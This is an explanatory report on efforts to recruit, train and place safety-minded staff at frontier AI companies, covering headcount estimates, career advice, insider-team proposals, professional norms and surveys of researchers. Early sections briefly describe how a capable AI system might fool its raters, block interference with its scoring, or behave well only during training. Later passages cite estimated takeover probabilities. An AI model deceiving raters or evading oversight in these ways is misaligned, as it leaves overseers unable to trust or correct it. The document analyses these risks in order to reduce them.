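# Recruiting and training AI developers to reduce the risks of advanced AI

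## Who builds advanced AI and why it might matter for risk

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Together with Elon Musk's xAI, they employ more than 11,000 people. Over the past decade, a loose network of charities, funders and training programmes has tried to influence who those people are, what they know about the dangers of the technology, and which jobs they take. It aims to improve control over AI, meaning people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether this works, and some think it makes matters worse.

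### The risk, and the decisions that bear on it

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) roughly define a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction. Sotala and Yampolskiy focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, and worry mainly that it could do harm nobody intended, even when its owners mean well. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), adds other routes to disaster: deliberate misuse of AI, new sensors and weapons that upset the nuclear balance, and a slow decline in society's ability to think its problems through.

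Unintended harm can occur without anyone building a malicious machine. Suppose developers train an assistant by trial and error, rating its answers for helpfulness and adjusting it towards whatever rates well. The ratings are only a stand-in for real help. A weak system earns good ratings mostly by being useful, but a far more capable one could earn them more easily by fooling the raters and, in the extreme case, by making sure that nobody can interfere with the scoring. Burden and colleagues describe a further difficulty. Even if developers reward exactly the right thing, the system may only appear to pursue it during training and then pursue something else in use.

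Four kinds of decision inside a company affect how much of this danger reaches the world. The first is what to train and what sort of reward to use. The second is how to test the result, and a system that behaves well only when watched will pass a shallow test. The third is when to release the model, often with a rival close behind, and Burden and colleagues name competitive pressure as a reason a developer might skimp on safety. The fourth is which customers may use the model and for what, and which employees can copy or alter it. Few employees make any of these decisions alone, but many people's judgement goes into each one. Researchers design the tests, engineers notice when a result looks odd, and managers decide whether it is worth a delay.

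Good judgement at one company does nothing directly about a careless competitor. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people often forget that making some AGIs safe is not enough. Either most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, have to be safe, or something has to stop the others from doing considerable harm.

### Selection, training and placement

Selection means choosing which candidates to admit to a programme or job. For example, one round of a three-month AI policy fellowship at the research organisation IAPS drew thousands of applications, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Training means teaching people about the risks and possible remedies. BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, runs courses that have reached more than 7,000 people. Placement means steering trained people towards particular employers or roles, which 80,000 Hours does through a public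 job board and individual advice. Many programmes combine these activities. Fellowships such as MATS, for example, select applicants and then match them with mentors. The general name for this work is capacity building, though 80,000 Hours prefers "fieldbuilding".

The main dispute is over where these developers should work. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the 80,000 Hours job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work, when some of them looked more like lobbying or engineering support. This objection relies on a distinction between safety work and capabilities work that is used throughout the debate. Safety work mainly aims to make AI systems less dangerous, and includes security and company policy as well as research. Capabilities work mainly aims to make the systems more powerful.

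Safety and capabilities research differ in their main aim, but their effects overlap. Burden and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that the two are more entangled than people sometimes think, since understanding what its operator intends is part of a system's intelligence and also part of what would make it safe. A researcher who gets a model to follow instructions better has therefore arguably done both kinds of work. Company structure can blur the line further. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research together under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. One could also read it as putting safety closer to the people who build the models. Either way, outsiders can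 now learn less from an organisation chart about who does what.

A job title doesn't reveal what someone believes. Safety-minded staff are employees in any role who treat catastrophic risk from AI as a serious concern, and some of them do capabilities work. Samin claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people at Anthropic do so because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong, and "dozens" is an impression more than a count, but such people clearly exist. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first stage of training a model, normally considered capabilities work), then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public post. The post drew 159 million views and, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton,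 2026), brought existential risk to the centre of conversation.

### How many people do safety work

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people worldwide working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew roughly thirtyfold, from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. These figures include policy and other non-technical jobs as well as research.

The 2017 figure comes from Benjamin Todd and the later one from Stephen McAleese, whose *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up each organisation's staff in full-time equivalents. It counts 620 technical workers in 2025, while a growth curve fitted to earlier data had predicted 484. (The LessWrong copy gives 604, but the difference is unimportant.) If the total was over a thousand, some 400 people or more must have been in non-technical work. The analysis counts only 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

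A second count, of staff at AI companies, comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate".

Mentat points out that the count of 373 comes without a definition of a safety role, although alignment research (getting a system to act on the values its developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), trust and safety (policing abuse by users) and policy are different jobs. It also puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, so the average describes neither company. A year's hiring could explain some of the gap between the 200 and McAleese's 15, but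 most of it probably comes from different definitions. McAleese counted teams that do technical safety research full time, judging their size partly from what they publish, and that method misses people who do some safety work alongside other duties. A count of 200 must include much more than research. Neither number is exactly wrong, but anyone who quotes one should know what it includes.

The worldwide total has the same problem. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had "over a thousand" people in 2025, BlueDot's alumni would make up most of it, which is hard to believe. Either the field has grown a lot since then, or the two figures use different definitions of a safety role.

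The 11,000 figure includes many people who don't build AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Vacancies may not reflect existing staff, but if a quarter of the 11,000 worked in sales, the safety share of the remainder would be about 4.5%, which is higher but still small. The total is also changing. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, across all functions. If it had 200 safety staff at the start, it would need about 155 more to keep the same proportion.

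The counts indicate that people whose job is safety are a small minority at the frontier companies, on any definition anyone has tried. They don't measure how many safety-minded people work there.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals to give up AI or regulate it are older than proposals to influence the people who build it. Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines in the nineteenth century. By the time Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the field, other writers had suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research, a federal board with power to forbid dangerous projects, and an international treaty under which states would restrict research once experts agreed there was cause for concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected giving up AI because nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like it. They favoured regulation but were unsure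 what form would work. Their more relevant point for this report is that rules may fail if developers follow only the letter of the law and privately think the fears overblown, so it might be necessary to convince developers as well as governments.

An earlier view was that the people most worried about advanced AI should build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, as Burden and colleagues recount, and the institute only later turned to studying the technology's dangers. *On the Promotion Of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2016) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which outsiders impose on developers, from intrinsic ones, which make developers want to build beneficial AI. The Asilomar Principles, a list of norms for AI, followed a year later. The first, which *Research for Beneficial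 Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) treats as the root of all the others, is that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". By then, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the success of deep learning had brought talent and money into the field, and technology companies had begun their own safety research. Efforts to convince developers, once aimed at a scattered research community, increasingly had to consider who worked at a few firms.

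### Five positions

Some people want more safety-minded staff inside the frontier companies, so that those who decide what to train and when to release it take the danger seriously. Others would rather change what developers in general want, through professional norms and ethics training that also reach people no safety programme would recruit. Advocates of vetting and licensing worry about giving the wrong person access, since one careless or hostile insider can undo everyone else's care. A more critical group argues for refusing to work at these companies, because they believe able recruits, whatever their motives, help build the technology they fear. Still others favour binding rules, because they expect commercial incentives to override the good intentions of staff whenever the two conflict.

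Some of these views are compatible. One can favour both licensing and ethics training, and many people who want binding rules are glad to have careful people in the companies in the meantime. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. If courses and fellowships mostly attract people who would have gone into safety work anyway, spending more on them achieves little, however good the teaching. If employees can't persuade a company to make decisions that cost it money, placing them there achieves little beyond the research they do. Programmes may also cause acceleration, meaning that more powerful AI arrives sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it. A programme could fill the companies with capable, conscientious people who influence decisions and still leave the world worse off, if the harm from bringing dangerous systems forward outweighed the gain in safety.

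## The case for placing safety-minded people inside AI companies

The first argument for working inside a frontier AI company is access. These companies make the key decisions, and the strongest models run on their computers. On this view, people who want to make those models less dangerous will usually get further by working inside the companies.

80,000 Hours' review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument and draws on three surveys of people the charity regards as experts. A safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models to study, more computing power, better experimental equipment, more information and stronger collaborators. Someone who writes the company's rules for releasing models can talk to the people who will have to follow them. The charity adds that some of these jobs are very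 hard to fill, because they require great skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a detailed understanding of both the risks and the technology. If the company would otherwise have left the post empty, the recruit's counterfactual effect (the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them) is nearly everything the job achieves.

A careful company might also change how its rivals behave. In 2023 Anthropic published a frontier safety policy, which commits it to specific precautions when its models reach certain levels of capability. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced within a year. A leading company could also share its safety research, give a credible warning if it found danger in its own models, and lobby for helpful laws. It can do most of this better if it stays at the front of the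 field, so it has to keep building powerful AI while giving safety enough priority to make that worthwhile. 80,000 Hours thinks this balance looks difficult to maintain.

### Which jobs, and for what purpose

80,000 Hours' overall recommendation is "it's complicated", and much depends on the role. The charity favours technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, work on the company's rules for safe release, and information security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Each of these jobs addresses a particular danger, so the charity thinks a person doing one can reduce risk even if the employer as a whole is making things worse.

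The charity recommends avoiding most other jobs, including sales, marketing, communications, design, fundraising, HR, operations and research to make models more powerful. It reasons that their main effect is to help the company succeed, which brings powerful AI closer. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leadership and structure enough to feel enthusiastic about its success.

The boundary is not sharp, though. 80,000 Hours believes that training larger models on more data probably does most to speed up AI, and that fine-tuning a finished model or building products with it does less. An operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company might do a lot of good. Some safety research also speeds up AI. The charity's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings), which made models easier to control but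 arguably also sped up the whole field.

80,000 Hours says the chance to influence an AI company's culture and decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for safety-minded people to take a job there. It treats such influence as a bonus for someone who already has useful work to do. An employee can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, but in many cases this probably won't make a difference, and it could backfire. For example, someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. The charity advises employees to spend almost all of their working time doing the job well, since criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer.

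That advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the hope that safety-minded staff will influence the big decisions about training and release. According to the charity, they are there mainly to do research, security and policy work, and anything they achieve by persuasion is a bonus.

### Ten people at a careless company

80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to join a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. But the company that matters most may not be like that. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Shlegeris, who works at the research organisation Redwood Research, imagines a developer that is in a rush, incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk, but they don't take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. Ten of its employees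 do take that danger seriously. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from the company if they were really thoughtful about it, and that every major AI developer should have at least some staff like them.

The ten people have little power. They can't order anyone to do anything, and at most they can make firing them more trouble than leaving them alone. Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also ask almost nothing of other staff, because the company will drop any that make other people's work harder. The ten do have a fair amount of freedom, since Shlegeris assumes a company that runs like a start-up, where people can mostly go ahead with what they want to do. Within their own team, they can build things as complicated as they like.

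Ten people can't invent everything they need, and Shlegeris expects that far more people who worry about catastrophe will be working outside the company than in it. Outsiders should therefore prepare research that the ten could use on a small budget. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce the risks from their own models. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the concerned staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a disaster there and leave research meant for general use to people at other companies.

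Commenters on the post challenged both the budget and the influence. One of them, drawing on experience at Google, argued that ten people in a research staff of a thousand would get less than their 1% share of computing power, perhaps 0.3%, if the company didn't value their work. But the same commenter thought that people could do useful safety work with 0.3%, so the size of the budget may not matter much.

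The disagreement about influence is more serious. The critic held that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, since even finding out what is going on in a fast-moving company of a thousand people means pestering busy colleagues. Another commenter worried that companies might learn to avoid hiring such people, or might move their most important project to a small trusted group that excludes them. Someone defending the post conceded that some of the ten people would need a political savvy that is unusual among safety researchers. If that's right, a training programme meant to supply such teams would have to look for skill at office politics as well as research.

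*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) extends the idea to futures with different levels of political will to deal with misalignment. Greenblatt had developed many of the original ideas in conversation with Shlegeris, so this isn't an independent check. In Plan D, a small team inside the company, much like Shlegeris's ten, works with limited computing power and very little support. In Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt's estimates, listed in a table by Charbel Raphael, put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. They also put the chance of ending up with Plan D at 45%, higher than for any other plan, and the chance of ending up with Plan E at 15%.

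On these numbers, turning every Plan E future into a Plan D future would lower the total risk by 4.5 percentage points, from about 38% to under 34%. That would be a very large benefit for the cost of a few dozen salaries. But the inputs are one researcher's guesses. A company that tolerates a safety team also probably differs from one that doesn't in other ways, such as having less reckless managers, so the team can't be responsible for the whole 30-point gap.

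An extra safety-minded person also adds less value at a company that already has many. Shlegeris usually advises people not to quit a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on the person's skills. He doesn't extend the argument to Anthropic, where he thinks many people would already try to put reasonable measures in place. He says it might still make sense to work there, especially for someone whose research other companies could use.

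### Joining a company one thinks is dangerous

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying what advanced AI might do to the world. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He gives several reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He expects the content of that document to matter more as models become more capable, and he thinks his background suits the work especially well. After years of writing about frontier AI development from a distance, he also wants to see how it works in practice and get closer to the people most likely to carry out safety plans.

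He concedes much to the other side. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in such a disaster. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he says, nobody would let any company, including Anthropic, develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with today's knowledge.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the objection to his own job that better instructions won't help much if most of the danger from misalignment comes from models that disobey them. He replies that an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly written, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well developers can get a model to follow them.

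Carlsmith separates the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm from the question of whether he should work there. He thinks it does more good, though he is less sure than he'd like to be, and he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even when that would cripple its business. Employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm by default, though a particular job can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith believes some people he knows are right to work at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

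Some people think that those who worry about AI should campaign to restrain its development, and that they can do this best from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith also supports restraint, but he points out that a pause would help mostly by giving people time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He calls this a real concern, says his particular job is better done at Anthropic, and otherwise accepts that he is adding to the problem.

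One commenter said that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working toward an international treaty. The first criticism implies that Carlsmith is inconsistent, which seems unfair, since one can grant an objection without finding it decisive. The second is stronger. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking, so readers can't check the comparison his decision most depends on.

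### How one company might change the others

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described three ways a leading company can reduce risk.

A careful AI company can invent safety measures and then do the tedious work of making them practical enough for rivals to adopt without falling behind. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed a lot of subsidised research before it became competitive. Responsibility can also help a company hire. If the best engineers prefer careful companies, other companies have to become more careful to attract them. A company can also study its own models and how people use them, and publish the findings, which are useful even if no competitor changes anything.

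All of this is easier for a company with the most powerful or most popular models, so the company has to compete hard. A few years earlier, Karnofsky wasn't sure anyone could do that and still prioritize safety. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had done better than he expected, partly because many of its best people had joined to work on safety. Spending on safety therefore offsets some of its own cost by attracting talent. But he also called it a very strong possibility that fiercer competition would absorb nearly all the company's resources within a couple of years.

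The evidence that inexpensive safety measures spread between companies is mixed. One of Karnofsky's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which other developers widely adopted. As he acknowledges, critics reply that it spread because it made products better and was never really about safety. This is a problem for the whole approach, because companies most readily copy profitable measures, which they might well have found themselves.

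Karnofsky told the interviewer, Wiblin, that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy played an important role. The aim of working on companies is to improve the situation, though he doesn't expect this work alone to make it good. He compares it to a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that pressed companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Companies made promises quickly and, by his estimate, kept perhaps half of them or more, while changing the law would have been far harder.

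The campaigners were outsiders, however, so the analogy supports pressuring companies better than it supports joining them. Karnofsky connects the two by saying that somebody has to work out which cheap measures are worth demanding. Insiders with access to the models and the workflow could be good at that, though he doesn't say only they could do it.

### Where to go, when to leave and who profits

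Karnofsky and Shlegeris disagree about which companies the next recruit should join. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that out of every ten talented people who care a lot about safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find and one or two to a less responsible one. He argues that people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that if most of the best recruits went to the worst companies, being responsible would put a company at a disadvantage in hiring. He also thinks careless companies partly fill the gap themselves by moving capabilities staff into safety work when safety staff leave, so a newcomer may only do work that a reassigned employee would have done. He has the impression that people who went where they thought the need was greatest have tended to come away disappointed.

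The two positions are closer than they seem, because out of a hundred such recruits, Karnofsky's rule would send ten to twenty to the less responsible companies, enough for one or two of Shlegeris's teams. The interviewer suggested first making sure that every company has a minimal group, then sending people where they will do their best work. The choice also depends on the job. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is useful whatever the company is like, but that communications work helps only if the company deserves to succeed.

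80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins to be ready to quit, both financially and psychologically. It recommends keeping friends outside the company, because people's views drift towards those of their colleagues, and warns that high pay and rewards for staying have kept some people in jobs longer than they thought right. Leaving hasn't always freed people to speak, either. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

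Carlsmith says he'll leave if he concludes that the job was a mistake, and that being unable to write as much as he wants in public would be a strong reason to go. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only his writing about his work there. Karnofsky, asked what would make him halt development if he ran a company, described a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In a less clear case, his decision would depend on whether stopping was likely to influence governments or other companies. Shlegeris's advice weighs against quitting readily, because his ten people are most valuable at the sort of company that a conscientious person would want to leave.

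Money complicates most of this testimony. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and the interviewer put the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky says people should take this into account and shouldn't trust him. The conflict of interest was also part of his reason for joining the company, since a nonprofit's great asset is its neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral anywhere. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is the organisation Karnofsky cofounded. Carlsmith has decided to accept his shares for now, but plans to live so that he can afford to lose both their value and the job. Shlegeris sets no condition about money. These financial ties don't refute anyone's arguments, but they are a reason to rely more on claims outsiders can check, such as which company has the better models, than on insiders'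 judgements of Anthropic's character.

### What the case has to assume

The modest case for working inside an AI company doesn't depend on several premises that people often attach to it. The particular job has to be good for the world, but the employer doesn't. The case doesn't require anyone to trust the company, change its culture or persuade its managers to give up money. It also doesn't require voluntary measures to be enough without laws, or every concerned person to join, and Karnofsky says he doesn't want them all to.

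The case for placing safety-minded people inside AI companies depends on there being useful work that the company will let them do. If the critic with experience at Google is right that every worthwhile measure inconveniences somebody, a team without influence will achieve little beyond its research. That research must then be better than what the same people could do elsewhere, and they have more options than they used to. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks, university groups and nonprofits such as METR, which works on tests for dangerous capabilities. The work must also reduce risk by more than it adds by speeding up AI development, which is more plausible for a security engineer than for someone whose research makes the next model more useful.

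A more ambitious version of the case extends to people who do capabilities work to keep a careful company ahead, like the Anthropic employees Samin described. Their work doesn't reduce any particular danger, so it helps only if the company's success is good for the world. Even Carlsmith wasn't confident of that as he was joining.

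## The case for changing what developers want through norms and ethics training

Safety staff make up only a few per cent of the workforce at frontier AI companies, so other people do nearly all the work of building a model. Someone who cleans training data or speeds up a training run may never have applied for a safety fellowship, and may think the risks are exaggerated. Some people therefore want to change what developers in general care about, so that ordinary engineers look for safer designs without being told to.

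Baum made this case in a 2017 paper. At the time, the AI field was mainly trying to make systems more capable, with little regard for their effects on society, and most proposals for changing this involved rules. Baum thought developers' own motives mattered at least as much.

### Constraints, incentives and motives

Extrinsic measures are imposed on developers from outside. They can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, such as a ban on releasing untested models, or incentives, which make some designs more rewarding, such as a grant for safety research. Both usually rest on the premise that developers would otherwise choose something worse, so someone has to monitor them and punish those who cheat. Baum points out that penalties are especially weak here because no fine could make up for a catastrophe, and in the extreme case no one would survive to enforce it.

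Intrinsic measures change what developers want. Baum's examples start with social norms, a group's shared expectations about how its members should behave. A researcher might test a model for dangerous abilities because colleagues would find it strange not to. Respected messengers can help too, since an engineer who ignores a regulator may listen to a famous computer scientist. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many of the field's best-known figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Another measure is framing, which means putting the same request in more appealing terms. A developer bored by ethics may readily agree that a system that ignores its instructions is badly engineered.

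Baum's last example is stigma, or attaching shame to harmful work. It fits awkwardly among intrinsic measures, because disapproval is a punishment that other people impose, and it can deter someone who sees nothing wrong with the work. Baum accepts that social sanctions are, strictly speaking, extrinsic, though they can also help a norm form.

The more important part of the theory is how the two kinds of measure interact. Baum argues that the reaction of the people a rule governs can decide whether it works. Developers will mostly follow a rule unprompted if they approve of it, but if they resent it, the authorities will need to do far more policing, and the rule may even do harm. So someone who cares only about passing good laws still needs to understand the psychology of AI researchers. Baum found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and took examples from other fields instead,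 so the argument depends heavily on how well those examples fit.

### Dog waste, flags and companies in a race

Dog owners generally obey laws that require them to clean up after their pets, although the authorities rarely enforce these laws. Baum uses this example to show how effective a rule can be when people react well to it. Cleaning up takes a few seconds, the neighbours may be watching, and dog owners dislike the mess as much as anyone, so the law mainly settles what people can expect of each other.

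Some requests to AI companies are like this. Publishing the results of safety tests requires little sacrifice, and everyone can see who hasn't done it. Delaying a profitable model for three months requires much more, and outsiders may never learn that a worrying result called for a delay. A company that delays may also lose customers to a rival that goes ahead, whereas a dog owner who obeys the law loses nothing to a neighbour who doesn't. How much the company sacrifices therefore depends on what its rivals do.

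The two cases also differ in how much cheating people can tolerate. If 95% of dog owners clean up, the pavement is fairly clean. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that nearly all powerful AI systems may have to be safe, so 95% might not be enough for AI.

Norms should spread faster among AI researchers than among dog owners, because the researchers are more likely to know each other and expect to meet again. There are millions of dog owners but only a handful of frontier AI companies, whose researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers. Individuals may also be willing to follow a norm that their company would rather ignore, since an engineer who refuses to cut a test short doesn't personally lose market share.

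Baum's example of a rule that could backfire is a proposed US constitutional amendment to ban flag burning. Some people believe the ban would lead to more flag burning, because burning a flag would become a protest against government repression of free speech. Baum doesn't offer evidence that they're right.

The flag-burning example applies less well to AI than the dog-waste law does. Burning a flag is a quick and easy act of defiance, while nobody is likely to spend a fortune training a frontier model as a protest. The nearest equivalent might be an employee or a small group publishing a model's weights to defy a rule against it, which is easy once the model exists and which nobody can undo. A company's resistance would probably be quieter. Its lawyers would satisfy the wording of the rule, its engineers would treat the safety review as paperwork, and its lobbyists would try to get the rule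 weakened. Baum's general point about reactions still holds, but anyone drafting a rule for AI companies should worry more about grudging compliance than about open revolt.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

The easiest way to spread a norm is to write it down and ask people to read it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code made any difference.

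The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer, then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online or from an earlier study of business ethics. In one, participants had to decide whether to copy an employer's data onto a personal drive to work at home. Another resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which software cut diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an inspection.

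The researchers split the participants at random. They told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. On the dilemma resembling Dieselgate, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the software that evades the test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Of all 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 of the 42 who said they would write the software must have given that answer too.

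The experiment's result is weaker than it sounds. Participants in the comparison group had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the study measured what a code adds to a general appeal, which may do some good by itself. The groups were also small. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of about 50 would reliably detect only effects of 25 percentage points or more. Some questions left little room for improvement, since 59 of the 63 students would have stayed late at work rather than take the data home. The study gives good reason to doubt that handing developers a code will transform their decisions, but it tells us little about longer training, because a few minutes with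 a document is a much weaker treatment than a term of classes.

Earlier research on codes of ethics was mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a study of computer abuse by employees, such as breaking into systems or sabotaging a competitor's security, in which codes had little effect and people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. That finding is worrying for frontier AI companies, where hundreds of people may contribute to a model and each can reasonably feel that somebody else is responsible for its safety.

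More encouragingly, 19 students mentioned Dieselgate when asked whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to. Perhaps real cases teach better than principles do. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway. The 19 may also have remembered what the scandal cost Volkswagen, in which case they had learned to fear punishment rather than to care about clean air. Murphy-Hill, quoted by NC State (2018), still thought an up-to-date code was admirable, and said the open question was what the profession could do instead to promote ethical behaviour.

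### From opinions to conduct

Even a clear effect in that experiment would have shown only a change in what people said they would do. The researchers had first tried interviewing software engineering researchers about their own ethical decisions. They used imaginary dilemmas partly because they concluded that people might not remember such decisions or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face.

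McNamara and colleagues describe how Volkswagen engineers objected to the devices used to cheat emissions tests and raised this with management, but didn't go to the authorities. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. An ethics teacher might well have been pleased with the engineers, and a questionnaire about their opinions would have missed that their conduct differed.

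Ethics training makes an AI model safer only if an engineer who took it notices a problem, cares about it, speaks up, and gets someone to act. A survey at the end of a course can measure whether students know and care more than they did before, but not whether they'll speak up five years later with a release date approaching, or whether anyone will act on what they say.

Even changes in opinion are hard to attribute to teaching. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried about catastrophe. This suggests that teaching these ideas could raise concern, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. People who choose to attend lessons can also be unusually worried from the start. In *Views on AI Existential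 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median respondent at a Harvard event put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 40–60% before the event began. The median AI researcher had said 5% in an earlier survey that asked a slightly different question.

One argument for building ethics into ordinary computer science degrees is that the teaching reaches students who would never sign up for it. It also allows a fairer test of the teaching than comparing volunteers with everybody else, since those differences would mostly reflect who volunteers. A department could introduce the material in randomly chosen classes, and researchers could follow students from both groups into work and compare what they did there.

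### What AI researchers already worry about

Anyone hoping to change developers' norms needs to know what those norms are now. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, in what it believes to be the largest survey of AI researchers so far. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

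The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

That reading goes a little too far. The team put answers about "alignment and control" in a separate category, which accounted for another 4.0%, so up to 7% of respondents named a worry close to the ones that motivate safety programmes. More importantly, the question asked for one top worry, so someone can name misinformation and still think extinction is a serious possibility. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for reducing the risk of extinction to be a priority alongside other large risks, and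 didn't claim it should come first.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Most people would consider a 5% chance of that alarming in any other technology. The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher who thinks there's a 5% chance of disaster may reasonably worry more about something that's already happening.

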